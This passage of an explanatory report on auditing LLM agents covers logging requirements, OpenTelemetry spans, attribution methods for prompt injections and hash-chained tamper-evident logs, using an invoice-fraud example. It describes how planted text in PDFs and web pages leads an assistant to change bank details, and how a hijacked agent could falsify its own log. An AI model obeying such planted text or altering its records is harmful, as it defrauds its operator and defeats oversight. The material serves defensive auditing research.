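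Two monitors that read the same planted text are also more likely to fail together than a pair in which only one does. The wholesaler could sensibly pair an input classifier on incoming invoices with the rule from the previous section that holds the first payment after a change of bank details. The classifier might catch the planted text before the assistant acts on it. If the text gets past the classifier, its wording doesn't affect the rule, which only compares account numbers.

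Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Even a monitor that a persistent attacker can beat therefore makes the attack more visible, because each failed attempt may raise an alarm. If the fraudster needs five invoices to get one past the classifier, the wholesaler may have four flagged PDFs from the same sender before any money moves. Those PDFs help only if somebody keeps them and, when the provider runs the monitor, only if the provider tells the wholesaler about the alarms.

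## What must be recorded for a failure to be reconstructed?

The flagged PDFs would show the wholesaler what the fraudster sent, but not what the assistant did with it. Nian and colleagues explain what else a record needs with their example of the agent that disclosed customer data in an email. The recipient reports the disclosure the next day, and an auditor has to work out from the log what happened.

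### Five conditions for a usable record

The auditor's finding has five parts: the action, the circumstances in which the agent took it, whether the action complied with a given rule, who was responsible, and how far the record can be trusted. Each part depends on a different condition.

| Condition | What the log must contain | What the auditor can't decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | Each relevant action, in enough detail to reconstruct it | Which records the agent read and what the email disclosed |
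| Coverage of the whole run | Every phase, including retries, refusals and approvals | Whether the agent sent the email normally or got round a refusal |
| Checkable rules | Every fact the company's rules depend on | Whether the email broke a rule |
| A traceable chain of responsibility | Every person and component between the original request and the action | Whether the email goes back to the employee, another agent or an add-on |
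| Protected evidence | Safeguards that expose later changes to the log | Whether someone has edited the entries |

For the first condition, Nian and colleagues measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the average share of the necessary details that the log keeps for those actions. The wholesaler's log might list all 340 calls and score 100% on the first measure. But if an auditor needs the tool name, time, arguments and result to reconstruct a call, and the log keeps only the name and time, it scores 50% on the second. The auditor would know that the assistant updated some suppliers, but not what it changed.

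Coverage matters because the same final action can have different histories. In the email example, a policy check might have blocked the agent's first draft, and a person might then have approved a revised version. A log with only the database query and the final email would make this look like a routine run. Counting the phases in the log doesn't show how much is missing, because a log that covers nine phases out of ten may lack one step or a thousand. If the log has no entry for an approval, either nobody approved the email or the approval wasn't recorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

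The chain of responsibility is hard to record, even with tools built for the purpose. Aegis, the gate for tool calls described earlier, records which agent made a call but only part of the chain that led to it.

A run counts as auditable if it reaches a minimum score on every condition. The operator has to choose these minimums, and the paper gives no guidance on how high to set them. It also doesn't include a complete audit of a deployed agent.

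### When a rule becomes undecidable

An operator can log a great deal and still be unable to check a simple rule. Suppose the company in the email example has a rule that an agent may send customer data outside the company only after a person has approved that particular email. If π is the rule and L is the log, a check has three possible results:

π(L) ∈ {comply, violate, ⊥}

The symbol ⊥ means the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. Every rule needs certain fields, which Nian and colleagues call F_π. Here they are the recipient, the data in the email, the approval, and the order of events. The paper's proposition is that if any field in F_π is missing from every log entry that could help decide the rule, then π(L) = ⊥.

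Nian and colleagues call the result "not a deep result", and the proof follows almost directly from what it means for a rule to need a field. The auditor needs every field in F_π to decide the rule, so if one field is in none of the relevant entries, the set is incomplete and the rule is undecidable.

Suppose an agent's log has 10,000 entries, each with the tool, full arguments, result and time, but the format has no field for approvals. If the agent sent an email at 10:15, the log would be the same whether a manager approved it at 10:14 or nobody approved it, so an investigator couldn't tell from the log which happened. The format would need a field for approvals, because more entries without one would still leave that information out.

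If the harness writes an approval field for every email and leaves it blank when nobody has approved, a blank field shows that the agent sent the email without the required approval. If the log format has no such field, the log doesn't show whether anyone approved the email.

Later analysis can't recover a field that left no trace anywhere. The auditor could ask the manager, but would then rely on the manager's memory instead of the log.

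The proposition covers only rules that software can check mechanically. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires judgement, and the auditor may find the rule hard to apply even with the whole email in the log.

### Approvals and times in existing records

Kekatos and colleagues checked which of these fields exist in three public collections of agent runs: 6,899 runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, 571 records from R-Judge, and 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one.

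| Share of runs or records that contain | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| A confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| The recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| The object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Clock times | None | None | None |
| The state before and after a change | None | None | None |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

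AgentDojo has no approvals because its user sends only one message, at the start, and none of its 68 tools prompts for permission. STAC's users send several messages. A search of these messages found explicit permission in 39 of the 483 attacks, but the user gave it before the harmful step in only three of them.

An analysis of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, tested whether approvals are simply hard to record. The benchmark's rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and users send about seven messages per run. In 1,039 runs (52.5%), the user gave explicit permission before the change. Each time, the user was answering a message in which the agent had made no tool call, so the permission was a response to a proposal and not part of the original request.

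Of the τ-bench runs, 88.7% included a change, and about 59% of those had a recognisable approval. In the other 41%, the agent may have skipped the confirmation, or the user may have agreed in words that the search missed. With a dedicated approval field, it would have been possible to tell these cases apart.

These benchmarks measure attacks or task success, not what companies log. Their results still show that adding an approval field isn't enough. The wholesaler's clerk gives the assistant one instruction in the morning and reads a summary at noon, so an approval field in the assistant's log would always be blank. For the field to record anything, the wholesaler would first have to make the assistant stop and ask for approval.

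### A twelve-field record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each logged event. They name the fields without defining each one, so the descriptions below are partly inferred from how their rules use the fields. The example is the wholesaler's fraudulent change of bank details.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | When the event happened | 9:42 on 3 March |
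| actor | Who or what acted | The invoice assistant |
| tool | The software it called | The supplier database |
| action | The kind of operation | Update |
| object | What the action affected | One supplier's bank details |
| recipient | Who received money or data | Nobody yet |
| source | Where the data behind the action came from | A PDF attached to the eleventh email |
| approval_id | The approval that covers the action | Blank |
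| session_id | The run to which the event belongs | The morning run of 3 March |
| state_before | The value before the action | The old account number |
| state_after | The value after the action | The new account number |
| trust_domain | How far the operator trusts the source | Outside email, untrusted |

The stricter payee rules described earlier depend on where an account number came from and whether the payee was known before the run began. The source, trust_domain and session_id fields provide this information.

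The approval_id field links an action to a specific approval, instead of letting one approval cover the rest of the run. The identifier alone may not be enough. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also record how often the agent has used each approval, because an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash may carry out the same approved action several times.

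Timestamps let a monitor check rules with a time limit. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that allows an agent to export data only if someone consented in the past 24 hours. The monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and raised an alarm at an identical export 48 hours after. They had to write their own logs for this test because the benchmarks contain no timestamps.

The two state fields show what an action changed and what the operator needs to restore. If the wholesaler's log contained only the new account number, the wholesaler would need a backup or an old invoice to find the previous one.

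Kekatos and colleagues consider the twelve fields easy to record because the harness has all of them when it calls a tool. That seems too optimistic for some fields. The harness has the old account number only if something has looked it up first. Someone must decide which sources to trust before trust_domain can be filled in. The source may also be uncertain, since the model's reports of which text led to an action aren't reliable. If the new account number appears exactly in the PDF, ordinary code can find the match, but influence that passes through a summary or the agent's memory is harder to trace.

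### What OpenTelemetry captures

Operators can use an existing format instead of designing their own. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for the data that programs produce about their own operation. The basic unit is a span, which records one operation with its start and end times. The project's conventions for generative AI define spans for querying a model, running an agent and executing a tool.

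OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format unless the user switches. Two agents that support OpenTelemetry may therefore produce logs in different formats.

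By default, the span for a tool call contains the tool's name and description, an identifier for the call, and the type of any error. The operator has to turn on recording of arguments and results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises developers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. It cites storage costs, regulation, and the need to control access to user data separately from operational data.

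With the default settings, the wholesaler's log would show that the assistant called the supplier database at 9:42 without an error. It would probably also show how many tokens the model read, but not the text. With content recording on, the log could include the new account number and the hidden text from the PDF. The text might still be incomplete, because the conventions let developers offer a way to filter or shorten messages.

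Some information has no standard field, whatever the settings. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list includes identifiers for the agent and the conversation, but nothing for an approval, the authority under which the agent acted, or the trustworthiness of a source. Operators can add their own fields, but other companies' software may not recognize them.

OpenTelemetry also lets operators save money by keeping only a sample of their data. A sample is enough to measure response times, but if the wholesaler kept a random tenth of its runs, it would have a 90% chance of discarding the one with the fraud.

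Shah and Kathrotia of Google measured how much the missing information matters by trying to detect faults from different kinds of log. They created 120 harmless runs and 120 with a planted fault, such as an injection with a forged origin or an old approval that the agent reused. Their own log format adds a record whenever content moves from one place to another, such as from a web page into the prompt or from the prompt into the agent's memory.

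| Log | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | Harmless runs flagged, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 |
| OpenTelemetry's generative AI spans | 28 | 42 |
| Shah and Kathrotia's format, checked by ordinary code | 110 | 0 |
| The same format, with checks by a model as well | 118 | 0 |

The check on the OpenTelemetry spans raised 42 false alarms. Users had approved sensitive actions in the harmless runs, but the spans contained no lasting record of the approvals, so the check flagged the actions. When a log doesn't show whether a rule was broken, a monitor that must either raise an alarm or not raise one will get some cases wrong either way.

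The new format's near-perfect score is less informative because the same researchers designed both the format and the faults. The test is better evidence of what standard spans lack than of how well the new format would work for unfamiliar failures.

### What operators log in practice

There seems to be no public survey of what operators log, but product documentation gives some idea of the defaults. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, considers OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's software library the most mature, while community projects cover Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service. The OpenAI add-on records prompts and answers only if users turn this on. According to documentation from Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can produce OpenTelemetry data itself, including the conversation identifier, model and tool name. An operator who keeps such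 defaults could end up with a list of events that contains little of what the agent read or wrote.

Nian and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects. Their scanner reported 617 security problems, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of cases, the problem was a tool that accepted unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but the scan did not examine logging and covered no commercial products. The count may also be too high. When the group scanned the agent OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

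The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging much more than OpenTelemetry does by default. It advises organisations to log every tool call, including its parameters, its target system and whether someone approved it. It also advises logging which documents the agent retrieved and any changes to the agent's permissions, model version or standing instructions. For tool results, it recommends recording only whether the call succeeded and how much data came back. At the wholesaler, such a log would identify the PDF but might not contain its hidden text, so an investigator would still need the original email.

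Nian and colleagues also propose a short disclosure form, the Auditability Card, which developers would publish with an agent system. It has one question for each of the five conditions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. On the sample card for Aegis, the answer to the sixth is that there is no built-in recovery. The wholesaler could ask these six questions before buying an agent.

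### The cost of recording

Short records take up very little space and time. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, a record averaged 524 bytes and usually took between 12 and 22 microseconds to write. Recording a condensed version of the conversation took longer, about 82 microseconds, because the software compared the identifiers before and after condensing. Aegis adds a longer delay, 8.3 milliseconds per call, because it checks each call as well as recording it.

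At the wholesaler, each call would produce one record for the action and one for the result, totaling about 1,130 bytes. A run of 340 calls would produce about 385 kilobytes of records and take about 13 milliseconds longer. A year of working days would produce less than 100 megabytes. A large operator with a million runs a day, each with a thousand records, would have to store about half a terabyte a day.

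These records contain identifiers, labels and hashes (short codes computed from a text), and they point to the full text in a separate store. The space that text takes up depends heavily on how the operator saves it. OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the chat history that the model received, which grows with every query. If a run's prompt grew evenly to 100,000 tokens over 340 queries, saving every prompt in full would take roughly 70 megabytes, while saving each message once would take about 0.4 megabytes.

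Screenshots are much larger than text. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand steps by an agent operating a graphical interface would take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. The operator can't retake a screenshot if the screen has changed. Using a language model to check the record, for example to see whether a summary still includes the user's restrictions, requires an extra query for each check.

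### Personal data and secrets in the log

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a failure may contain much of what the agent read, which for the wholesaler includes suppliers' account numbers and private emails. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they keep. They suggest redaction, selective recording and restricted access, but don't establish which of these would leave enough detail for an audit.

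Redaction, like a missing field, can make it impossible to determine whether a rule was broken. If the wholesaler's software replaces every account number with the word "removed", a reviewer can tell from the log that the assistant changed a supplier's details and made a payment, but not whether the payment went to the new account.

Hashes avoid part of this problem. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing a hashed copy of a prompt with its time, user and model if the full text is too sensitive. The same text always produces the same hash, so an investigator who still has the PDF can confirm that the agent read exactly that text. If the email is gone, the hash doesn't reveal the email's contents. An operator also can't search hashes for a suspicious phrase.

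Hashes work better for short values such as account numbers. The investigator could see that the account in the payment matches the one in the changed supplier record without seeing either number. But someone who stole the log could hash possible account numbers until one matched. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and an encrypted or access-controlled store for any full text that reviewers need.

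Deleting logs on a schedule can also conflict with the need to reconstruct failures. Shah and Kathrotia argue that if an agent saves something from a conversation to its long-term memory, the operator must keep that part of the conversation for as long as the memory exists. Suppose the wholesaler deletes its logs after 30 days, but the assistant remembers a false account number from an invoice and uses it on day 60. The investigator would find the memory but not the invoice. The wholesaler could keep the relevant messages longer or delete the memory along with the log, subject to any legal minimum for keeping records.

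Logs can also leak passwords and access tokens. Li and colleagues list such leaks among the typical weaknesses of deployed agents. Recording tool arguments in full makes leaks more likely, because an agent may pass a token as part of a call. Anyone who can read the log could then use the token to act as the agent. An investigator needs to know which credential the agent used, but not its value, so the harness can replace each secret with an identifier before it writes the entry.

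## How is a harmful action traced back to the input that caused it?

With a good log, the wholesaler's investigator can find the call that replaced the supplier's bank details at 9:42. The log lists the lookups, updates and payments around it in order, but it doesn't show why the assistant made this call. In ordinary software, the investigator could read the program and find the line that triggers an update. But the assistant's model chose the call after processing its whole prompt, which contained the clerk's request, nineteen emails and the results of earlier calls, and any of that text could have influenced the choice.

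*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a poisoned document may have induced it, and the log entry looks the same either way. The key question about an injection, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), is whether malicious content influenced a later tool call, one of its arguments, or something the agent wrote to memory. Working this out is called attribution.

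### From a web page to a later session

The planted text may no longer be in the prompt when the agent takes the harmful action, because the harness may have condensed it or saved it to long-term memory. Either step can also change what the text says. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, programs that condensed conversations kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. In another, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits on how far to trust it when merging stored notes.

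Shah and Kathrotia's main example is a five-step chain. The table applies it to the wholesaler, whose clerk has told the assistant never to change bank details without a phone call to the supplier.

| Step | What happens | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | The assistant opens a supplier's web page that contains a planted instruction | The source of the text, a trust label, a hash, and the call that fetched it |
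| 2. Condensing | The page is long, so the harness condenses the conversation and loses the clerk's rule | The user's constraints before and after condensing |
| 3. Remembering | The assistant saves the page's "new account number" to long-term memory | Identifiers of the text behind the note, with its trust label |
| 4. Acting | In a later session, the harness loads the note and the assistant changes the bank details | The memories loaded, and the inputs and approval behind the action |
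| 5. Undoing | The harness restores the files, but the model server keeps data from the abandoned session | Identifiers linking the restored files to the server's stored data |

The investigator works backward from the change of bank details. The record of that change leads to the memory note, the record of the note leads to a piece of text, and the record of that text leads to the web page. These links between each piece of content and its sources are called data lineage. Without the link recorded in step 3, the trail would end at a note the assistant wrote, and the incident would look like the assistant's own mistake.

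The comparison recorded in step 2 shows that the assistant was no longer working with the clerk's rule. Step 5 matters because model servers save intermediate calculations for text they have already processed. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, calculations left over from an abandoned session changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text. The agent could therefore still be affected after an operator restored the files and deleted the note.

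### How much lineage helps

In their test on 240 runs, described earlier, Shah and Kathrotia also measured how often each kind of log led to the step that caused the planted fault. They then removed one group of fields at a time from the full records:

| Log | Cause found, of 120 faulty runs |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 13 (10.8%) |
| Tool calls only | 20 (16.7%) |
| Full records | 118 (98.3%) |
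| Full records without lineage | 58 (48.3%) |
| Full records without approvals and server identifiers | 78 (65.0%) |
| Full records without comparisons of condensed text | 100 (83.3%) |

Because the same researchers designed the faults and the records, the 98.3% is close to a best case. The percentages also depend on the mix of faults, which was 20 runs of each of six kinds. Without the comparisons of condensed text, for example, tracing failed in 18 more runs, about as many as there were runs in which condensing had dropped a constraint. The results are good evidence that lineage matters for faults that pass through memory or summaries, but they don't show how often an operator would find the cause of a real incident.

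Lineage is also hard to preserve when the harness summarises a conversation. A cautious harness gives a summary the lowest trust label of anything that went into it, so one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. The label then gives little indication of where a particular sentence came from. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

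Even a perfect lineage record can leave many possible causes. If all nineteen emails were in the prompt when the assistant changed the bank details, all nineteen are recorded as inputs to that action, and the investigator still has to work out which of them made a difference.

### Finding the responsible step in an ordinary log

Most operators don't have such detailed records, so researchers have tested how well a language model can find the cause of a failure by reading an ordinary log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the best-known benchmark, Who&When, which contains failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The task is to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the system succeed. The best of the three original methods found that step in only 14.2% of cases.

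Results have improved considerably since then. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, ran the original methods again with newer models and compared them with more recent ones, including their own. They also used Who&When Pro, a larger successor. With the model GLM-5.2, the methods found the exact step this often:

| Method | Who&When, 184 runs | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 17.9% | 69.7% |
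| Judge one step at a time | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| Repeatedly halve the log | 31.5% | 64.3% |
| Best other method | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

DeFA uses a language model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones. It lists suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and looks for the correction that would have saved the task. In one run, a browsing agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12. A second agent compared it with another ranking at step 16 and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so the answer first given at step 19 was five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the failure to step 16 because the ranking retrieved at step 12 was correct.

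The two benchmarks differ in how their creators established the right answer. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) notes that people labelled the Who&When failures by reading the logs, without checking whether a correction would have changed the outcome. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's creators planted one error in each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause.

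Even a test on failures with known causes can mislead, because a method may find the causes by a shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step separately, without information about how one step affects another. The classifier still picked the labelled step in 91.9% of 3,276 records, while always picking the last step was right in 52.1%. In a set of retail tasks described in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always picking the last step was right 96% of the time. A high score may therefore reflect where the errors are or how they are worded, and a real incident may lack those clues.

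These benchmarks mostly concern agents that fail a task by mistake. After an injection, the agent may have completed its task, and the investigator needs to find the text that caused the harmful action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, which is the point where the run first deviated in a way that led to the failure. At the wholesaler, the origin is when the planted text entered the prompt, and the decisive step is the update to the supplier's record. The investigator already knows about the update, so a method that identifies only that step doesn't help.

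### Following a graph back from the harm

Several methods turn the log into a graph whose points represent things like emails, memories, decisions and actions, with arrows showing how one led to another. Li and colleagues propose one such format, called Agent-BOM. An audit starts from something suspicious, follows the arrows backward to a source and forward to the effects, and then checks whether the paths meet the conditions for a particular kind of failure. To count as hijacked, a goal must differ from the user's request, its backward path must reach an untrusted source, and its forward path must reach an action. The forward search could also reveal that the same PDF left a note in the assistant's memory, which would affect later runs.

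An injection is difficult to trace through the data passed between calls because its steps may share no data. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to download a program from a web page and upload it to a code repository. Planted text on the page makes the agent register an attacker's access key, read the user's email, verify the account and clear its own working memory. The agent also finishes the upload, so legitimate and malicious calls alternate in the log. Clearing the memory requires no data from the other malicious calls, so a graph based on shared data can't connect it to them.

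The program AgentTracer looks for the connection in the agent's written reasoning. For each tool call, a language model extracts what the agent based its decision on, and the program links the call to that source. It also works out what the user's request permits, including unstated steps such as finding a file before sending it. It marks calls that use an unauthorised operation, act on the wrong target or break a condition. AgentTracer follows the marked links backward from the known harmful call. If they begin in outside content, it reports an injection and the log line where the content entered.

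Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks in a log that also contained 9,000 unrelated tool calls. It found the exact entry point in 94% of cases. In a comparison on 100 attacks, it again scored 94%, while the best rival scored 76% and Agent-BOM scored 43%. Two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, found about 70% of the entry points just by reading the log, but only about half of the calls they listed as part of the attack belonged to it. The researchers had to rebuild some rival methods from published descriptions, so those methods' scores may be too low.

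AgentTracer needs the agent's reasoning, which many operators can't see in full. When the researchers linked calls only by their order in time, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% on another set of attacks. The reasoning may also misrepresent why the agent acted, although AgentTracer uses it only where it matches a successful call in the log. The search also can't start until somebody notices a harmful tool call, which at the wholesaler might not happen until the unpaid supplier phones.

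When an attack passes through memory, AgentTracer can look up the earlier session that created the stored note and continue tracing from there. It found the entry point in more than 85% of 45 such cases, but the researchers consider 45 cases too few for a general conclusion.

### Locating the planted passage

An entry point may be a web page of thousands of words in which only two sentences are hostile. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that narrows the search to the hostile passage. The tool first cuts the text into short segments at points where the meaning shifts between neighbouring words. It then uses a detector to find the shortest stretch from the beginning of the text that looks contaminated. The last segment in that stretch probably contains part of an instruction, so the tool sets it aside and repeats the search until the rest looks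 clean.

Detectors respond to instructions, so this search could find "change the supplier's account to" and miss the number that follows. PromptLocate therefore also checks the text after each instruction. If a small language model assigns the remaining text a lower probability when a segment is included, the segment probably doesn't belong there.

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the program found 96% of the planted words, and 98% of the words it marked were planted. In the Slack tasks it found only 73%, but removing them still cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 5%. On the other main benchmark, the search took about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics card.

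Another test split one instruction across three consecutive product reviews. A detector that checked each review separately missed 32% of the planted reviews and flagged 44% of the genuine ones. PromptLocate, which checked the reviews in groups, missed 2% of the planted reviews and flagged 1% of the genuine ones. A shop could use these results to find the accounts that posted the planted reviews.

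PromptLocate searches text already known to be contaminated, so it won't find an attack that went undetected. Finding a planted passage doesn't prove that the agent obeyed it. Most injections fail, and the assistant may have read the hidden text, ignored it and changed the bank details for another reason.

### Rerunning the task without the passage

A more direct test is to run the task again without the suspected passage. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about what caused an agent's behaviour needs this kind of evidence, because someone reading a finished log can't tell a cause from something that merely accompanies the failure. In their example, a benchmark of 24,000 agent runs, the planted text arrived in a reply from an outside service in 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify.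 That doesn't show such replies are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of all the classified tasks delivered the attack that way.

For the rerun, the investigator restores the state from just before the agent read the passage, removes the passage, leaves everything else as it was and lets the agent continue. The effect of the passage is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm | passage present) − P(harm | passage removed)

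In an invented example, the wholesaler's investigator sets up a copy of the supplier database and a dummy payment service. The investigator runs the assistant 20 times with each of three versions of the PDF:

| Version of the PDF | Runs in which the assistant changed the bank details |
|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 20 |
| Hidden passage replaced with harmless text of the same length | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary paragraph replaced instead | 7 of 20 |

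The estimated effect is 30% − 0% = 30 percentage points. The passage is replaced rather than deleted to keep the prompt the same length, because length alone can affect how a model behaves. The third version is a control for the possibility that any edit to the PDF would change the behaviour.

The investigator needs many runs because a model's output varies even when its input doesn't. If the investigator ran the edited PDF only once and the assistant left the bank details alone, that would be weak evidence. With a harm rate of 30%, it would happen 70% of the time even if the passage made no difference. Running each version 20 times gives much stronger evidence, because if the passage were irrelevant, all six changes to the bank details would fall among the runs with the original PDF only about 1% of the time.

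Although the assistant ignored the passage in 14 of the 20 original runs, it never changed the bank details when the passage was absent, so the passage very probably caused the changes that did happen. The test can miss a cause if the fraudster sent two emails with the same instruction. Removing either one might leave the harm rate almost unchanged, so neither would appear to be a cause until the investigator removed both.

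A restored state may not reproduce the original run if the save was incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed program in place of a model. Five copies of each saved state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Saving that position too eliminated all the differences.

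The final result was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. An investigator should therefore compare an unedited rerun with the original log before relying on an edited one. The investigator also has to undo the agent's changes before each rerun. If the supplier database already contains the fraudster's account number, the assistant may pay that account even if the PDF is clean.

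A run on a hosted model may be impossible to replay exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one hosted model with the same random seed, a number meant to make the output repeatable, and none of four comparisons matched. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. The sample is small, but it suggests that customers of hosted models should compare harm rates over many runs instead of expecting any single run to repeat. If the provider has changed the model since the incident, the new rates may not apply to it.

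*Artifact-to-Capability* describes Agentic Attribution, which avoids a full rerun. It holds the harmful action fixed and measures how the action's probability changes as more of the earlier conversation is included. It also deletes individual sentences to see which ones drove the action. The published analysis covers only eight runs. Methods that score text by probability need detailed probability figures from the model, which Jia and colleagues could not get for GPT-4o, a hosted model.

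### Injection or ordinary error?

Agents also do things their users never asked for even when nobody is attacking them. Yao and colleagues used AgentTracer to check steps against the user's request in 100 logs without any injection. It marked 38 of 394 steps as departures, and a review found that 25 were real and 13 were false alarms. An unauthorised action is therefore a reason to look for planted text, but it does not prove there was any.

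AgentTracer reports an injection only if the chain of unauthorised steps begins in outside content. That rule helps, but an ordinary error can begin there too. If the assistant misreads £1,450 on a genuine invoice as £14,500, the payment also traces back to an outside document. Yao and colleagues did not run the full trace on their injection-free logs, so their results don't show how often AgentTracer would report such an error as an attack.

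Investigators can often identify the cause by reading the suspected source. If the new account number appears only in white-on-white text addressed to an AI assistant, someone probably planted it. If the number appears in nothing the assistant read, and the log is complete, the model probably made it up. Harm is harder to trace when the action contains no distinctive value to search for. An assistant that leaves an urgent email out of its summary may be following a planted instruction or may have overlooked the email, and the best available test is to run the task repeatedly.

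Filtering out hidden instructions would not prevent some frauds, because they involve no injection. AgentTracer treats a request such as "pay the bill in bill.txt" as permission to take the payee and the amount from that file, but not to follow other instructions in it. If a fraudster sends a convincing fake invoice with their own account number in the usual place, the assistant pays it as the clerk asked, a mistake a human clerk could also have made.

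An incident can also have both kinds of cause. In the five-step example, an attacker planted the instruction, but the harness lost the clerk's rule through an ordinary fault. The investigator can test separately whether removing the web page or keeping the rule would have prevented the harm, and may find that either would have been enough. Shah and Kathrotia note that tracing a technical failure to its source is different from deciding who is legally responsible for it.

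All of these methods depend on the log being genuine. Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change it. If the wholesaler's assistant can write to its own log, planted text could make the assistant add a false entry naming another supplier's email as the source of the new account number. The investigator would then trace the fraud to the wrong company.

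## How can an operator know that the log is complete and unaltered?

The hijacked assistant could blame another supplier because it could write to its own log. To prevent this, the wholesaler can have other software write the log and keep it where the assistant can't change it.

### Who writes the record

Shah and Kathrotia have the harness keep the log. A model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong, but the harness runs each tool call and can copy the exact arguments and result directly. It appends the record to a store that the agent can't modify. The agent's files and memory are unsuitable for the log because the agent can change them. The conversation history is also unsuitable because the harness deletes part of it when undoing a failed step.

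At the wholesaler, the harness could send each record to a separate server that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Planted text might still make the assistant name the wrong supplier in its summary, but the log would show which email the assistant had opened.

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that an agent's records of itself can be useful but can't settle a dispute with a third party. They also want each outside service to record the requests it receives, to provide an account that doesn't depend on the agent's report.

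*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, lets agents without a verified identity write their own logs and recommends that the first record disclose this. For other agents, a separate component such as a gateway should write the records and sign them with its own key. Sharif reasons that such a component has no incentive to leave anything out. The software has none, but the wholesaler would own the gateway and may well have an incentive to omit records if it faced a claim for damages.

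If a gate refuses a payment but the software logs the refusal only after the run, the entry doesn't prove that the gate acted in time. Sharif therefore requires the log to record a refusal before the action would have run. In high-risk systems, every payment needs an authorisation record before it and a result record after it. If an investigator finds an authorisation without a result, either the run crashed or a record is missing.

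A log can still be incomplete or altered even if the agent can't access it. Shah and Kathrotia note that an attacker could flood the harness with events or steer the agent to a channel that the harness doesn't log. They leave out an operator who rewrites the stored log.

### A chain of three records

An employee or intruder with access to the log server could still edit old records. A hash chain can expose such edits by including in each record the hash of the one before it. Sharif gives this formula:

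prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS converts the previous record to a standard form, so that any two programs get identical bytes from the same content. SHA-256 computes a hash from those bytes, and "hex" encodes the hash as 64 characters. The first record has no predecessor, so its field for this hash is empty.

The example below uses invented hashes of four characters. The last column is not part of the record; anyone checking the log computes it.

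| Record | Content | Hash of previous record | Computed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:41, opens the PDF in the eleventh email | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 9:42, changes a supplier's account from 4417 to 9032 | 7c1e | b20f |
| 3 | 9:45, schedules a payment to account 9032 | b20f | 5d88 |

Suppose an employee working with the fraudster edits record 2 so that the new account number reads 4417. The edited record has a different hash, say e913, but record 3 still contains the original hash, b20f. The mismatch shows that someone has changed record 2.

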